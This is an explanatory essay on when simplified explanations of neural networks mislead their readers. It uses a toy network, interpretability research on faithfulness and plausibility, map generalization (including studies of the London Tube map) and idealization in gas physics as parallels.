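# When a simplified explanation of a neural network becomes misleading

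## What does an explanation of a neural network leave out?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by doing a very long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers design the program's general structure, but nobody writes the rules it follows. Those rules come from training, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs on many examples are good enough. The trained network often works extremely well, but the people who trained it usually cannot explain how it works.

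Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out how neural networks work. It produces explanations, which are simplified accounts that a person can follow. An explanation can be a picture, a score, a diagram, a smaller model or a piece of text. An engineer may rely on one to fix a fault, and an auditor may use one to decide whether a system is safe to release. All explanations leave out most of the network's computation, and some also get part of it wrong.

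### Weights, activations and mechanisms

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Once training ends, they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input on the way to its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for lay readers, describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words that go into a model and the words that come out.

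A toy network, small enough to write out in full, has both. It has three inputs, A, D and C, each either off (0) or on (1), and one output that is also off or on. In between sit three neurons, units that each compute one activation:

- D neuron = D
- C neuron = C
- Both neuron = D + C − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- Output = D neuron + C neuron − 2 × Both neuron

A also connects to all three neurons, but each connection has a weight of 0, so A has no effect. The network outputs D, reversed when C is on.

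With D on and C off, the three activations are (1, 0, 0). Mathematicians treat such a list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion in which the numbers change together. Moving along (1, 0, 0) raises only the D neuron's activation, while moving along (1, 1, 0) raises the D and C neurons' activations equally. In a language model, the lists contain thousands of numbers. Each neuron in the model has its own direction, given by a fixed list of numbers. The neuron multiplies this list by its activation and adds the result to a running total that passes through the network, as Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Researchers call a pattern in the activations a feature when they treat it as one unit of meaning, such as "this text is in Russian".

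Researchers disagree about how often a single neuron is already such a unit. For years, many believed that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, that the field had mostly misread its evidence. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job. Even if that estimate holds up, a list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

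An explanation of a network's mechanism would describe the steps by which the network gets from an input to its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps. They contrast this with an appeal to a general law. The law that all metals expand when heated correctly predicts that a metal rod will expand, but the mechanism is that the heated atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart on average.

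They also borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a machine's computation is for, which algorithm it follows, and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. Researchers know essentially everything about how the hardware carries out a neural network's arithmetic. They can inspect any weight, repeat any run exactly and change any activation, but they mostly don't know which algorithm the network follows.

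### The complete record of a computation

Because nobody hides the arithmetic, one explanation is always available: write down every step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. For the toy network with A and D on and C off, it has four lines, each listing the inputs in the order A, D, C:

- D neuron: 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
- C neuron: 0 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0
- Both neuron: 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 − 1 = 0
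- Output: 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 − 2 × 0 = 1

Every line is true, and together they prove that this network gives this output for this input. A patient reader could also work out the general rule from them, since they include all the weights, even the zeros that cut A off. But Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion weights, and it uses nearly all of them in a multiplication and an addition for each word or part of a word it reads. At fifty operations to the page, the record for a single word would fill more than a billion pages. If some input had no effect on the answer, the record would contain that fact, but no one would find it among so many pages.

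The straightforward explanation has problems besides its length. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi score it against virtues drawn from the philosophy of science. It is causal, accurate, precise, consistent and open to refutation, but it does not compress the weights and yields no new predictions. It handles each input separately, so it does not show what two inputs have in common. It also gives every weight the same prominence, although a small change to any one of them typically leaves the network's performance unchanged. They conclude that this full record is a valid but bad explanation.

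They tie understanding to compression instead. Someone who has the equation of a pendulum and its starting position can throw away the table of its positions, because the equation reproduces them. They point out that being shorter is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

Some explanations of networks, like the pendulum's equation, lose nothing. Researchers who study mechanisms have often hoped to find more of them. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an influential statement of this aim by Elhage and colleagues, who compared their work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Source code leaves out which part of the chip holds which number at which moment, but programmers rarely need to know this. Similarly, "the network outputs D,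 reversed when C is on" leaves out the neurons, weights and arithmetic, but still gives the correct output for all eight possible inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that an explanation is an approximation and therefore loses information by definition. They use the pigeonhole principle: there are far fewer explanations short enough to read than computations to explain, so some different computations must share an explanation, which cannot be exactly right about each of them. The argument shows that gaps will exist, but it doesn't show how many there are or whether they matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or range of inputs.

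Gross and colleagues, whose work Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss, measure this trade-off by turning an explanation into a mathematical proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. A brute-force proof, which corresponds to the straightforward explanation, gives a tight guarantee but takes an enormous amount of computation. A proof that uses an explanation of the mechanism takes less computation to check, but its guarantee tends to be weaker. Better explanations reduce the trade-off but don't eliminate it.

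Two of the largest research groups have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety within about 18 months.

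### The kinds of explanation in use

Feature attribution scores each feature of an input (here, a piece such as a word or a pixel) by its influence on the output. A saliency map, or heat map, displays these scores on the input, as bright patches on a photograph or shaded words in a sentence. It leaves out how the network combined the marked parts to produce the output.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labeled examples to detect a property in a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

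A replacement model is a simpler model that researchers train to imitate part of a network and then study in its place. Replacement models are often built with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features in training and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from it. A circuit is a small set of components and connections, usually the network's own, that researchers consider responsible for one behavior.

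Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activations from those descriptions alone. The rebuilt versions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, so 20% to 40% was lost. The descriptions also introduced errors. For example, a description of activations from a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions.

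Researchers often check these with an intervention, which means deliberately changing an activation to see what happens to the output.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation that convinces its reader may not fit the network, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and "plausibility" for how convincing it is to people. They give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It will produce explanations that sound right to people, regardless of how the network it is supposed to explain reached its decisions.

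They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an unconvincing one would at least put the judge on guard. The judge can't tell whether the explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully. That would require already knowing how the model reached its prediction, in which case the judge wouldn't need the explanation.

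An explanation can help people make better decisions without describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust outputs that come with highlighted words and distrust those that come with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions improve. But the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached any of its outputs.

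Output agreement is the share of inputs on which an explanation predicts the same output as the network. It is easier to measure than faithfulness, and researchers sometimes call both "faithfulness". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the first "behavioural" faithfulness and the second "explanatory" faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a chosen set of inputs. Inferring faithfulness from output agreement requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the model assumption. They identify it as an assumption behind the field's tests and leave its merits for later discussion.

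Taken literally, it is false. A second network could have just two neurons, one that is on when D is on without C and another that is on when C is on without D, and output their sum. It would give the same output as the toy network for every possible input but compute that output by different steps.

### Two summaries of the toy network

Suppose the toy network is run only on ordinary data, in which D always equals A and C is on in 1% of inputs. Someone who cannot see the weights asks what the network does. Summary 1 is "it outputs D", and Summary 2 is "it outputs A, reversed when C is on".

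| A | D | C | Occurs in ordinary data? | Network's output | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | yes | off | right | right |
| on | on | off | yes | on | right | right |
| off | off | on | rarely | on | wrong | right |
| on | on | on | rarely | off | wrong | right |
| on | off | off | never | off | right | wrong |
| off | on | off | never | on | right | wrong |
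| on | off | on | never | on | wrong | wrong |
| off | on | on | never | off | wrong | wrong |

Summary 1 is right on 99% of ordinary inputs and wrong exactly when C is on. Summary 2 is right on all ordinary data but gives the wrong cause. It fails when someone changes A while holding D fixed, because the output doesn't change.

On ordinary data, then, Summary 2 has higher output agreement than Summary 1, 100% to 99%. If all eight rows counted equally, the summaries would tie with four correct each. Neither figure shows that Summary 1 has the right input but lacks an exception, while Summary 2 has the exception but the wrong input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an everyday parallel to Summary 2. Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks, and hot weather may well drive both. A shopkeeper could forecast sales from reports of attacks, but preventing the attacks would not reduce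 sales.

Whether either summary does harm depends on who relies on it. A clerk who only needs to predict the network's ordinary outputs can use Summary 2 without ever being wrong. An applicant who relies on it and changes A to get a different decision will waste the effort. Summary 1 would serve that applicant well on most days, but it would badly mislead an inspector looking for the rare condition under which the network does the opposite of what it normally does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that the best explanation depends on the concepts its readers already have and what they want to do. Crude steering of a model, for example, may need less precision than a guarantee about its behavior.

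On this view, an explanation is misleading when a reader who uses it as presented forms false beliefs that matter for that reader's purpose. Calling it deceptive is a more serious charge, and people disagree about whether deception requires intent. Summary 1 could even count as an idealization, a deliberate falsehood like the physicist's assumption that gas particles do not interact, if whoever offers it mentions C. Explanations of real networks leave out far more than these two sentences do, and their readers cannot check them against a table of all the inputs. The remaining question is which of these losses are fair simplifications, and for whom.

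## When does a simplified map mislead its reader?

For centuries, mapmakers have left out features, simplified their shapes and moved them when drawing a map at a smaller scale, because a map that showed everything on the ground would be unreadable. They call this map generalization. Anyone can compare a map with the ground, so mapmakers have learned a good deal about which distortions readers can tolerate and which mislead them.

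### A river, a road and a railway

Suppose a river, a road and a railway run side by side through a narrow valley, with 30 meters between the center of each and the center of the next. On a map at 1:50,000, their centers are 0.6 millimeters apart, so lines half a millimeter wide just fit, with gaps of 0.1 millimeters. At 1:200,000, the centers are only 0.15 millimeters apart, and lines of the same width would overlap.

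To get from the first map to the second, the mapmaker has six main operations:

- Selection means choosing which features to keep. The river, road and railway stay, while the footpaths, the barns and most of the side streams go.
- Simplification means removing points from a line. A computer stores the river as a list of coordinates, and deleting the ones that add least to its shape leaves a river with fewer bends.
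- Smoothing means rounding off the sharp corners that simplification leaves behind.
- Merging means combining neighbors of the same kind. Four tracks outside the station become one line, and a row of cottages becomes one block.
- Exaggeration means drawing a feature larger than it is. At 1:200,000, the half-millimeter line for the road covers 100 meters of ground, although the road is only 10 meters wide. Where the road climbs out of the valley in nine tight hairpin bends, the mapmaker may draw three big ones.
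- Displacement means moving features apart so that they don't overlap.

In this valley, the mapmaker might leave the river where it is and shift the road and railway east until there are gaps of 0.2 millimeters between the lines. At the map's scale, the road is now 140 meters from the river instead of 30, and the railway is 280 meters away instead of 60. Both positions are false, but the map still correctly shows the river, road, and railway in order from west to east. At their true positions, readers couldn't have seen which side of the river the road is on.

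One displacement often forces another. The three lines and their gaps now take up 380 meters. If the valley floor is only 200 meters wide, the mapmaker also has to move the foot of the hill, or the railway will seem to run up the slope.

In *How to Lie with Maps*, the geographer Monmonier (1991) compares two government maps of an area near Northumberland, Pennsylvania, where a railroad and a highway cross a river. On the 1:250,000 map, the railroad and highway are smoother and farther apart than on the 1:24,000 map, to make room for bridge symbols. The 1:250,000 map also leaves out most of the streets, all the individual buildings and an island in the river. Mapmakers sometimes add detail too, such as typical bends in a stream so that readers recognize it as a stream. Those bends are invented, so counting them doesn't tell a reader how many the real stream has.

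How many features should survive? The German cartographer Friedrich Töpfer put mapmakers' usual practice into a formula, known as the radical law:

features on new map = features on old map × √(old scale number ÷ new scale number)

When a map is redrawn from 1:50,000 to 1:200,000, the fraction of villages kept is the square root of 50,000 ÷ 200,000, or one half, so a region with 400 villages on the old map has 200 on the new one. But the new map of that region is a quarter as wide and a quarter as tall, which gives it a sixteenth of the area. Each square centimeter therefore has to hold eight times as many villages as before. Selection alone is not enough to handle this crowding, so mapmakers also have to merge and displace features.

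Töpfer's law gives the number of features to keep, but not which ones. The Leventhal Map & Education Center's *Cartographic Techniques* describes a 1978 tourist guide from South Africa's apartheid government whose map left out Black settlements in favor of white cities, even where the Black townships had more people. A map like this could show the right number of settlements, all in the right places, and still give a false picture of where people lived.

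### The Mercator projection

The mapmaker in the valley could avoid displacement by using a bigger sheet of paper. A bigger sheet would not help with a world map, because nobody can flatten the surface of a globe without stretching it, so mapmakers can only choose what to stretch.

The Flemish cartographer Gerardus Mercator chose to preserve angles in his map projection. Deluca and Nelson, in *Little lies*, date the projection to 1569 and note that classrooms and online maps still use it. It is especially useful for navigation. To sail from one port to another, a navigator draws a straight line between them on the map, measures its angle from north, and holds that compass bearing (after the usual corrections) for the whole trip. The route usually isn't the shortest, but it is easy to follow.

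Mercator's map distorts sizes to preserve angles. The circle of latitude at 60 degrees, roughly the latitude of Oslo and Helsinki, is half as long as the equator. The map draws both at the same length, so it stretches places at that latitude to twice their proper width. To keep the angles right, it must also double their height. Areas there are therefore four times too large compared with areas at the equator, and the error grows toward the poles. Greenland looks as large as South America, although it is only about one-eighth the size.

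Monmonier considers the Mercator projection one of the worst choices for a wall map, but enormously valuable to a navigator. Someone comparing the sizes of countries should use an equal-area map, which keeps areas in proportion but distorts angles and shapes. No flat map can preserve both angles and areas. Whether the Mercator map is accurate therefore depends on what the reader wants to find out.

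### White lies and worse ones

Monmonier argues that "an accurate map must tell white lies", because too much detail would hide what matters. He is less definite about where worse lies begin. He warns of distortions that come from "ignorance, greed, ideological blindness, or malice", so a map can be seriously wrong without anyone intending it. But he also writes that a blunder is by definition not a lie.

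His examples show that intent is a poor guide to how much a map harms its readers. Some publishers of street maps add fake streets so that they can prove in court that a competitor copied them. These "trap streets" are deliberate falsifications, but publishers usually put them in out-of-the-way places where they are unlikely to confuse anyone. During the Cold War, Soviet mapmakers moved places on their maps to mislead military opponents about where those places were. Moving the railway in the valley changes the map in the same way, but the mapmaker does it to help the reader.

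A mapmaker's honest simplification can do more damage than a trap street. Near Rochester, New York, a driver heading west on one highway could not turn directly north onto another, because the builders had not finished the connecting lanes. Several commercial road maps marked the junction with the same diamonds they used for complete interchanges. Drivers who trusted the maps had to go on to the next exit and double back. Mapmakers normally group different things under one symbol, but here the symbol hid a missing connection, and drivers use road maps mainly to find connections.

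A map can mislead even when every mark on it is correct. Monmonier shaded the northeastern states by the share of homes that had no telephone in 1960. When he set the cutoffs between light, medium and dark at 10% and 15%, most states came out dark, which suggested that the whole region had poor communications. With cutoffs at 20% and 30%, only one state was dark and eight were light. Both maps used the same data, and both legends were correct. Monmonier (2005) returned to this point in *Lying with Maps*, writing that the way a mapmaker groups data can reveal a real pattern or encourage a misleading reading.

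### The London Tube map

The London Underground map, known as the Tube map, distorts distance much more than most maps do. Harry Beck sketched the design in 1931, and the Underground adopted it in 1933. Its lines run only horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees. Beck enlarged the crowded center, compressed the suburbs and left out everything above ground except the Thames. The stations on each line are in the right order and the connections are correct, but many distances and directions are wrong. For example, trains from Paddington to Notting Hill Gate run south, but on the map they seem to go west.

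A simplified map does no harm to a passenger who only wants to know where to change trains, but a passenger choosing between two routes to the same station might pick the one that looks shorter. Guo tested this in *Mind the Map!* with a survey of more than 250,000 trips from 1998 to 2005. Guo kept only trips with at least two plausible routes, which left 18,894 trips between 2,240 pairs of stations. The survey recorded only the routes that people took, so Guo generated the alternatives by computer, which gave each pair between two and six routes. Guo then measured each route's length on the map and took the real times for riding, walking and waiting from a planning model of the morning rush hour.

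A path-choice model estimates how much each property of a route matters to the people choosing. Guo's version, a multinomial logit model, gives every route a score:

score = (weight 1 × minutes on the train) + (weight 2 × minutes of walking) + …

The probability that a passenger takes a route is e^score for that route divided by the sum of e^score for all available routes. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the passengers' actual choices most probable.

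Guo fitted the model twice. The first version included real times, the number of changes and an adjustment for each of 17 major interchanges. Its weight for time on the train was −0.554, so each extra minute cut a route's odds against a rival by about 43%. The second version added the route's length on the map and its number of stations. The weight for time on the train shrank to −0.169, or about 16% per minute. Much of the apparent response to real time therefore seemed to be a response to the map.

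Guo compared the two influences by calculating their elasticities. An elasticity here is the percentage change in the probability of taking a route when its map distance or travel time rises by 1%. It was −0.0416 for distance on the map and −0.0194 for real travel time. Passengers were therefore about 0.42% less likely to take a route if it looked 10% longer on the map, but only about 0.19% less likely if it really took 10% longer. Both effects are small on average, but the first is 2.14 times the second.

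The gap was smaller among experienced passengers, but it remained. For people who used the Underground at least five days a week, the elasticities were −0.0387 for the map and −0.0229 for time, a ratio of 1.69. (A table in Guo's working paper has −0.0338 for the map, which would make the ratio about 1.48.) For first-time users, the ratio was 2.10. It was highest among passengers aged 60 or over, at 2.84, and those aged 16 to 25, at 2.78. These two groups responded to the map about as much as everyone else did, but less to time.

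Guo also looked at how the map shows interchanges, some as a single dot and others as two circles joined by a line. The model's adjustment for each interchange is higher when passengers are more willing to change there, after accounting for walking and waiting times.

| Interchange | Symbol | Adjustment without map distance | Adjustment with map distance | Guo's estimate of the symbol's effect on transfers per weekday |
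|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker Street | link | −0.512 | −0.298 | −216 |
| Bank/Monument | link | −0.638 | −0.430 | −147 |
| Oxford Circus | dot | 0.592 | 0.960 | +960 |
| Victoria | dot | −0.060 | 0.683 | +515 |

Guo concludes from these numbers that the link symbol discourages passengers from changing at the first two stations, and that the dot attracts them to the other two, which are already overcrowded. (The paper's text swaps the estimates for Oxford Circus and Victoria.) The estimates come from the model rather than passenger counts, and none is more than about 2% of a station's transfers.

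This conclusion is weaker than the one about distance. All four adjustments rose when Guo added the map to the model. From these rises, Guo concludes that the map had been putting passengers off at Baker Street and Bank/Monument but attracting them at Oxford Circus and Victoria. A consistent reading would be that the map put passengers off at all four stations.

### Doubts about the Tube study

Guo's summary of the main result, that passengers trust the map about twice as much as their own experience, is too strong, because someone who has taken the same route for years has no experience of the other one and can only judge it by the map. The comparison may also understate the effect of actual travel time. The second version of the model included the number of stations on a route, which Guo notes is a good proxy for travel time, so this number may have absorbed some of the effect of time.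 Guo could also measure the map exactly but had to take travel times from a planning model, and imprecise measurements tend to make a factor look less important than it is.

*The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) studied commuters after a strike on the Underground disrupted their usual routes. Many had to try new routes, and some never went back, which suggests that they had not been taking their best route. The effect was stronger for people who lived where the map is more distorted. This supports Guo's finding that the map affects real choices, but it fits better with the idea that commuters had never tried the alternatives than with the idea that they distrusted their own experience.

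Roberts and Rose (2017), in *Map-Induced Journey-Planning Biases for a Simple Network*, accept that the map affects choices but question what can be concluded from that. Guo had found a correlation of only 0.22 between the distances separating neighboring stations on the map and the real distances. Roberts and Rose point out that enlarging the center and compressing the suburbs lowers this figure even if each part of the map is faithful on its own. An overall distortion score therefore can't show how many passengers the map misleads.

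Roberts and Rose think banning distortion altogether would be an overreaction, and they would rather look at particular places on the map. On the London Underground map, two routes from Paddington to Bond Street look about equally long, but the one through Notting Hill Gate takes up to 15% more time. According to Roberts and Rose, about 30% of these journeys use it, while *A Survey on Transit Map Layout*, a 2020 review of the research, puts the figure at 40%. A mapmaker could correct this one spot. Making the whole map more accurate would add bends, which could make all routes harder to follow and lead passengers to choose worse ones.

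Experiments can show more directly whether changing a map changes people's choices, because researchers can give different people different maps. In *Do you believe in transit schematic maps?*, Grison, Leprévost and Morgagni asked 2,482 people who didn't live in France to plan routes on parts of the Paris regional rail map. On the standard version, 81.8% chose the eastern of two routes. When the researchers made the western route look longer, by increasing the ratio between the two lengths by 40%, this rose to 87.5%. A 20% increase had no clear effect.

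People who know a metro network may respond differently to changes in its map. In *Map Sensitivity vs. Map Dependency*, Xu (2017) used Washington's metro to test the common assumption that frequent riders pay less attention to such changes. Grison and colleagues report that in Xu's study, lengthening the direct route on the map by 20% moved 6% of frequent riders to the alternative, but lengthening it by 40% moved only 3.9%. They suggest that people who know a network accept a subtle change but not a glaring one.

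The Paris experiment also provides better evidence that how a map draws interchanges matters. On the standard map, 78.9% of the participants who had to change trains did so at Juvisy, a large station. When Grison and colleagues separated the station's two branches and ran another line between them, only 36.4% did. They expected the share to fall when they split the station's symbol in two as well, but it rose to 83.2%. More than a third of the answers on these two altered maps contained errors, mostly because participants misunderstood the interchange. None of the participants were making a real journey, so choosing a slow route had no consequences for them.

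### Scales, legends and accuracy standards

Mapmakers can warn readers about distortion in several ways, the most familiar of which is the scale. Monmonier thinks a bar marked with distances is the safest form, because it shrinks with the map when a newspaper prints the map smaller, whereas a printed ratio such as 1:50,000 becomes false. On world maps, where the scale varies from place to place, he approves of leaving the bar out, since readers would only try to measure distances with it.

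A map's legend explains its symbols, but usually not how the mapmaker decided what to show. Monmonier prints three land-use maps of the area around Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which a computer made from the same detailed data. One gives priority to towns, one to farmland and one to forest, and they look like three different landscapes. Each could suit a particular reader. Monmonier considers whether the title or description mentions such a bias an important clue to the mapmaker's integrity.

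The United States also has a formal test. Its National Map Accuracy Standards, last revised in 1947, set three tolerances for printed maps:

- On maps at scales larger than 1:20,000, at least 90% of the points tested must be within 1/30 of an inch of their correct positions.
- On maps at 1:20,000 or smaller, at least 90% must be within 1/50 of an inch.
- At least 90% of the elevations tested must be correct to within half a contour interval, which is the difference in height between one contour line and the next.

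Only a map that passes the accuracy test may carry a printed statement that it passed. At 1:24,000, the scale of the most detailed national map series, 1/50 of an inch on the map represents 40 feet on the ground.

The statement covers less than it seems to. Monmonier points out that the remaining 10% of points can be wrong by any distance. Inspectors test only well-defined points, such as road junctions and the corners of large buildings, and the guidelines encourage them to ignore features the mapmaker may have displaced. On the 1:200,000 map of the valley, the tolerance would be about 100 meters. The map could still pass, even though the road is 110 meters out of place and the railway 220.

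A map's printed accuracy statement can reasonably exempt features that the mapmaker moved for the reader's benefit. But someone who sees the statement and measures the gap between a road and a railway that were moved will get a wrong answer and have an official reason to trust it. An error rate for an explanation of a neural network could mislead in the same way if the testers didn't report which cases they had skipped.

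### Questions that a map was not drawn to answer

The entrances of Bayswater and Queensway stations in London are about 100 meters apart. The Tube map makes the gap look much bigger, and the two stations are on different lines. According to figures that Roberts and Rose obtained from Transport for London, about four journeys a day go from one to the other by train, with a change at Notting Hill Gate. The map correctly shows these passengers how to make the trip by Tube, but it was never meant to help them decide whether the Tube is worth taking.

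A good map makes this kind of mistake less likely by looking like a diagram. The Tube map has straight lines and regular angles, and no scale bar to tempt anyone into measuring. Some readers are still misled. *A Survey on Transit Map Layout* describes an experiment in which people received a simplified rail map of an unfamiliar city, along with a street map that stopped short of one station. When asked to guess where the missing station was, many, but not all, copied its exact position from the rail map, as if it were drawn to scale.

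Mapmakers also can't find out whether a map works by asking people if they like it. Five studies in the review compared users' ratings of transit maps with how well the same users performed, and found essentially no relationship. Users often preferred maps with which they performed poorly. The review cautions that some of the performance measures, such as seconds spent planning a route, may not matter much to passengers.

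Like the Tube map, the toy network's Summary 2 is reliable for one use and misleading for another. Readers can use it to predict the network's ordinary outputs but not to change them. Mapmakers could print a warning about this kind of problem because they start from a detailed survey and know what they have changed. Researchers who explain a large network have every weight but usually lack an equally detailed account of its algorithm, so they may not know which questions their explanation gets wrong.

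## When is a false assumption in a scientific model acceptable?

Scientists often reason from assumptions they know to be false. Physicists calculate how a puck slides across ice as if there were no friction, and economists model buyers as if they knew everything. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about which such idealizations are acceptable, and much of the argument concerns one example, the behavior of a gas.

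### Leaving something out and saying something false

A model of the solar system that gives only each planet's position over time leaves out the planets' colors and temperatures, but everything in it can still be true. If astronomers also treat the planets as perfect spheres, they add a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives this example and notes that many models both omit details and make false assumptions.

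Some philosophers use "abstraction" only for omissions that leave a description true but partial. Others, including Nancy Cartwright, also use it when scientists neglect a cause that matters. In a calculation, an omission can have the same effect as a false claim, because leaving a quantity out of a sum gives the same total as setting it to zero.

### Weisberg's three kinds of idealization

In 2007, the philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted idealizations by the reasons scientists have for making them. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, summarize the three kinds:

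- In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify a problem because they can't yet solve the full version, and they expect to remove the falsehood later. Galileo wanted to know how objects fall when nothing resists them. He had no way to remove all resistance, so he studied the case with the least resistance he could find and assumed that the result would be about the same. Scientists can now use a vacuum instead.
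- In minimalist idealization, scientists keep only the causes that make a difference. Boyle's law states that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume if the temperature stays the same. Physicists can explain it by assuming that the molecules never collide. In a thin gas, putting the collisions back wouldn't change the prediction, so physicists have no reason to do it, even with a faster computer.
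- In multiple-models idealization, scientists build several models that contradict one another, because no single model does everything well. The US National Weather Service uses three such models, having found that this gives the most accurate forecasts.

Rohwer and Rice add a fourth kind, in which scientists study an imaginary case to find out whether something is possible. Biologists once wondered why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. In the Hawk-Dove game, Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, while Doves display and retreat if attacked. Suppose winning adds 2 points and an injury subtracts 4. Two Hawks then average −1 each, two Doves get 1 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 while the Dove gets 0. If half the animals are Hawks, both types average 0.5 points, so neither displaces the other.

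The game assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is not true of any real species that fights this way. Rohwer and Rice argue that this does no harm, because the biologists only wanted to show that restraint could evolve without selection between groups. But the game does not show how restraint evolved in any particular species.

### One mole of carbon dioxide

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas in moles, R is a constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. In *Non-Factive Understanding*, Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out that the law does not mention molecules. Physicists introduce the false assumption when they derive the law from the behavior of molecules.

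The ideal gas law can be derived by assuming that gas molecules don't interact, so each can be anywhere in the container regardless of where the others are. Doubling the volume V doubles the places available to each molecule, so N molecules have 2^N times as many arrangements. In general, the number of arrangements grows in proportion to V^N. The pressure P equals kT (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature) multiplied by the rate at which the logarithm of this number rises with volume. The logarithm of V^N is N ln V, which rises at the rate N/V, so P = NkT/V. Since Nk equals nR (the number of moles times the gas constant), this gives the ideal gas law, PV = nRT.

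Real molecules take up space and attract one another. The van der Waals equation allows for both. For one mole of gas, it is:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Here, a represents the attraction and b the space the molecules take up. Reference tables give values for carbon dioxide of about 3.64 (in liters² × bar) and 0.0427 liters. At 300 K, or 27 °C, one mole (44 grams) has these pressures:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Error of the ideal gas law |
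|---|---|---|---|
| 25 liters | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% too high |
| 2.5 liters | 9.98 bar | 9.57 bar | 4% too high |
| 0.5 liters | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% too high |

In 25 liters, the gas is at about atmospheric pressure, and the molecules are so far apart that they hardly affect one another. In half a liter, the space the molecules take up adds almost 5 bar to the pressure, but their attraction to one another removes almost 15 bar. The van der Waals equation is also an approximation, so the true errors are slightly different.

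### Strevens's rule and how to check it

The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that scientists may distort only the factors that make no difference to what they are explaining, meaning those whose removal or change would not alter the outcome. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, he adds that a deliberate falsehood can be useful as a signal. A physicist who sets the forces between molecules to zero tells the reader that those forces do not help explain Boyle's law.

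Under this rule, a physicist may ignore the forces between molecules when explaining why the pressure of the gas halves if its volume doubles from 25 liters, but not when explaining why the same gas has a pressure of 40 bar in half a liter. Without those forces, the pressure would be 50 bar.

Philosophers often test an idealization by asking whether the predictions would change much if scientists replaced it with the truth, as Collin Rice, Rohwer's co-author, explains in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. For gases, physicists can do this with the virial expansion. For one mole, it is:

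PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

With only the 1 on the right, this equation is the ideal gas law. The B term corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, the C term for groups of three, and so on. Physicists can derive each term from assumptions about the forces between molecules, and add as many as they need.

Written in this form, the van der Waals equation gives B = b − a/RT, which is −0.103 liters for carbon dioxide at 300 K, and C = b², which is 0.0018 liters². In 25 liters, where the gas is thin, B/V is −0.004 and C/V² is about 0.000003, so the corrections are tiny and the false assumption works. In half a liter, B/V is −0.207 and C/V² is 0.007. Together, they lower the pressure to about 80% of the ideal value, so the assumption no longer works and the ideal value is about 25% too high.

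An accurate prediction alone would not show that the effects a model ignores are small. At 1,026 K, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 170.6 bar for the half liter of gas, less than 1% below the 172.0 bar given by the van der Waals equation. But the space the molecules take up adds about 16 bar, and their attraction to one another removes almost 15, so the two effects nearly cancel. (In real carbon dioxide, they balance at a lower temperature.) If the gas cooled, the effects would no longer cancel, and the ideal gas law would become less accurate.

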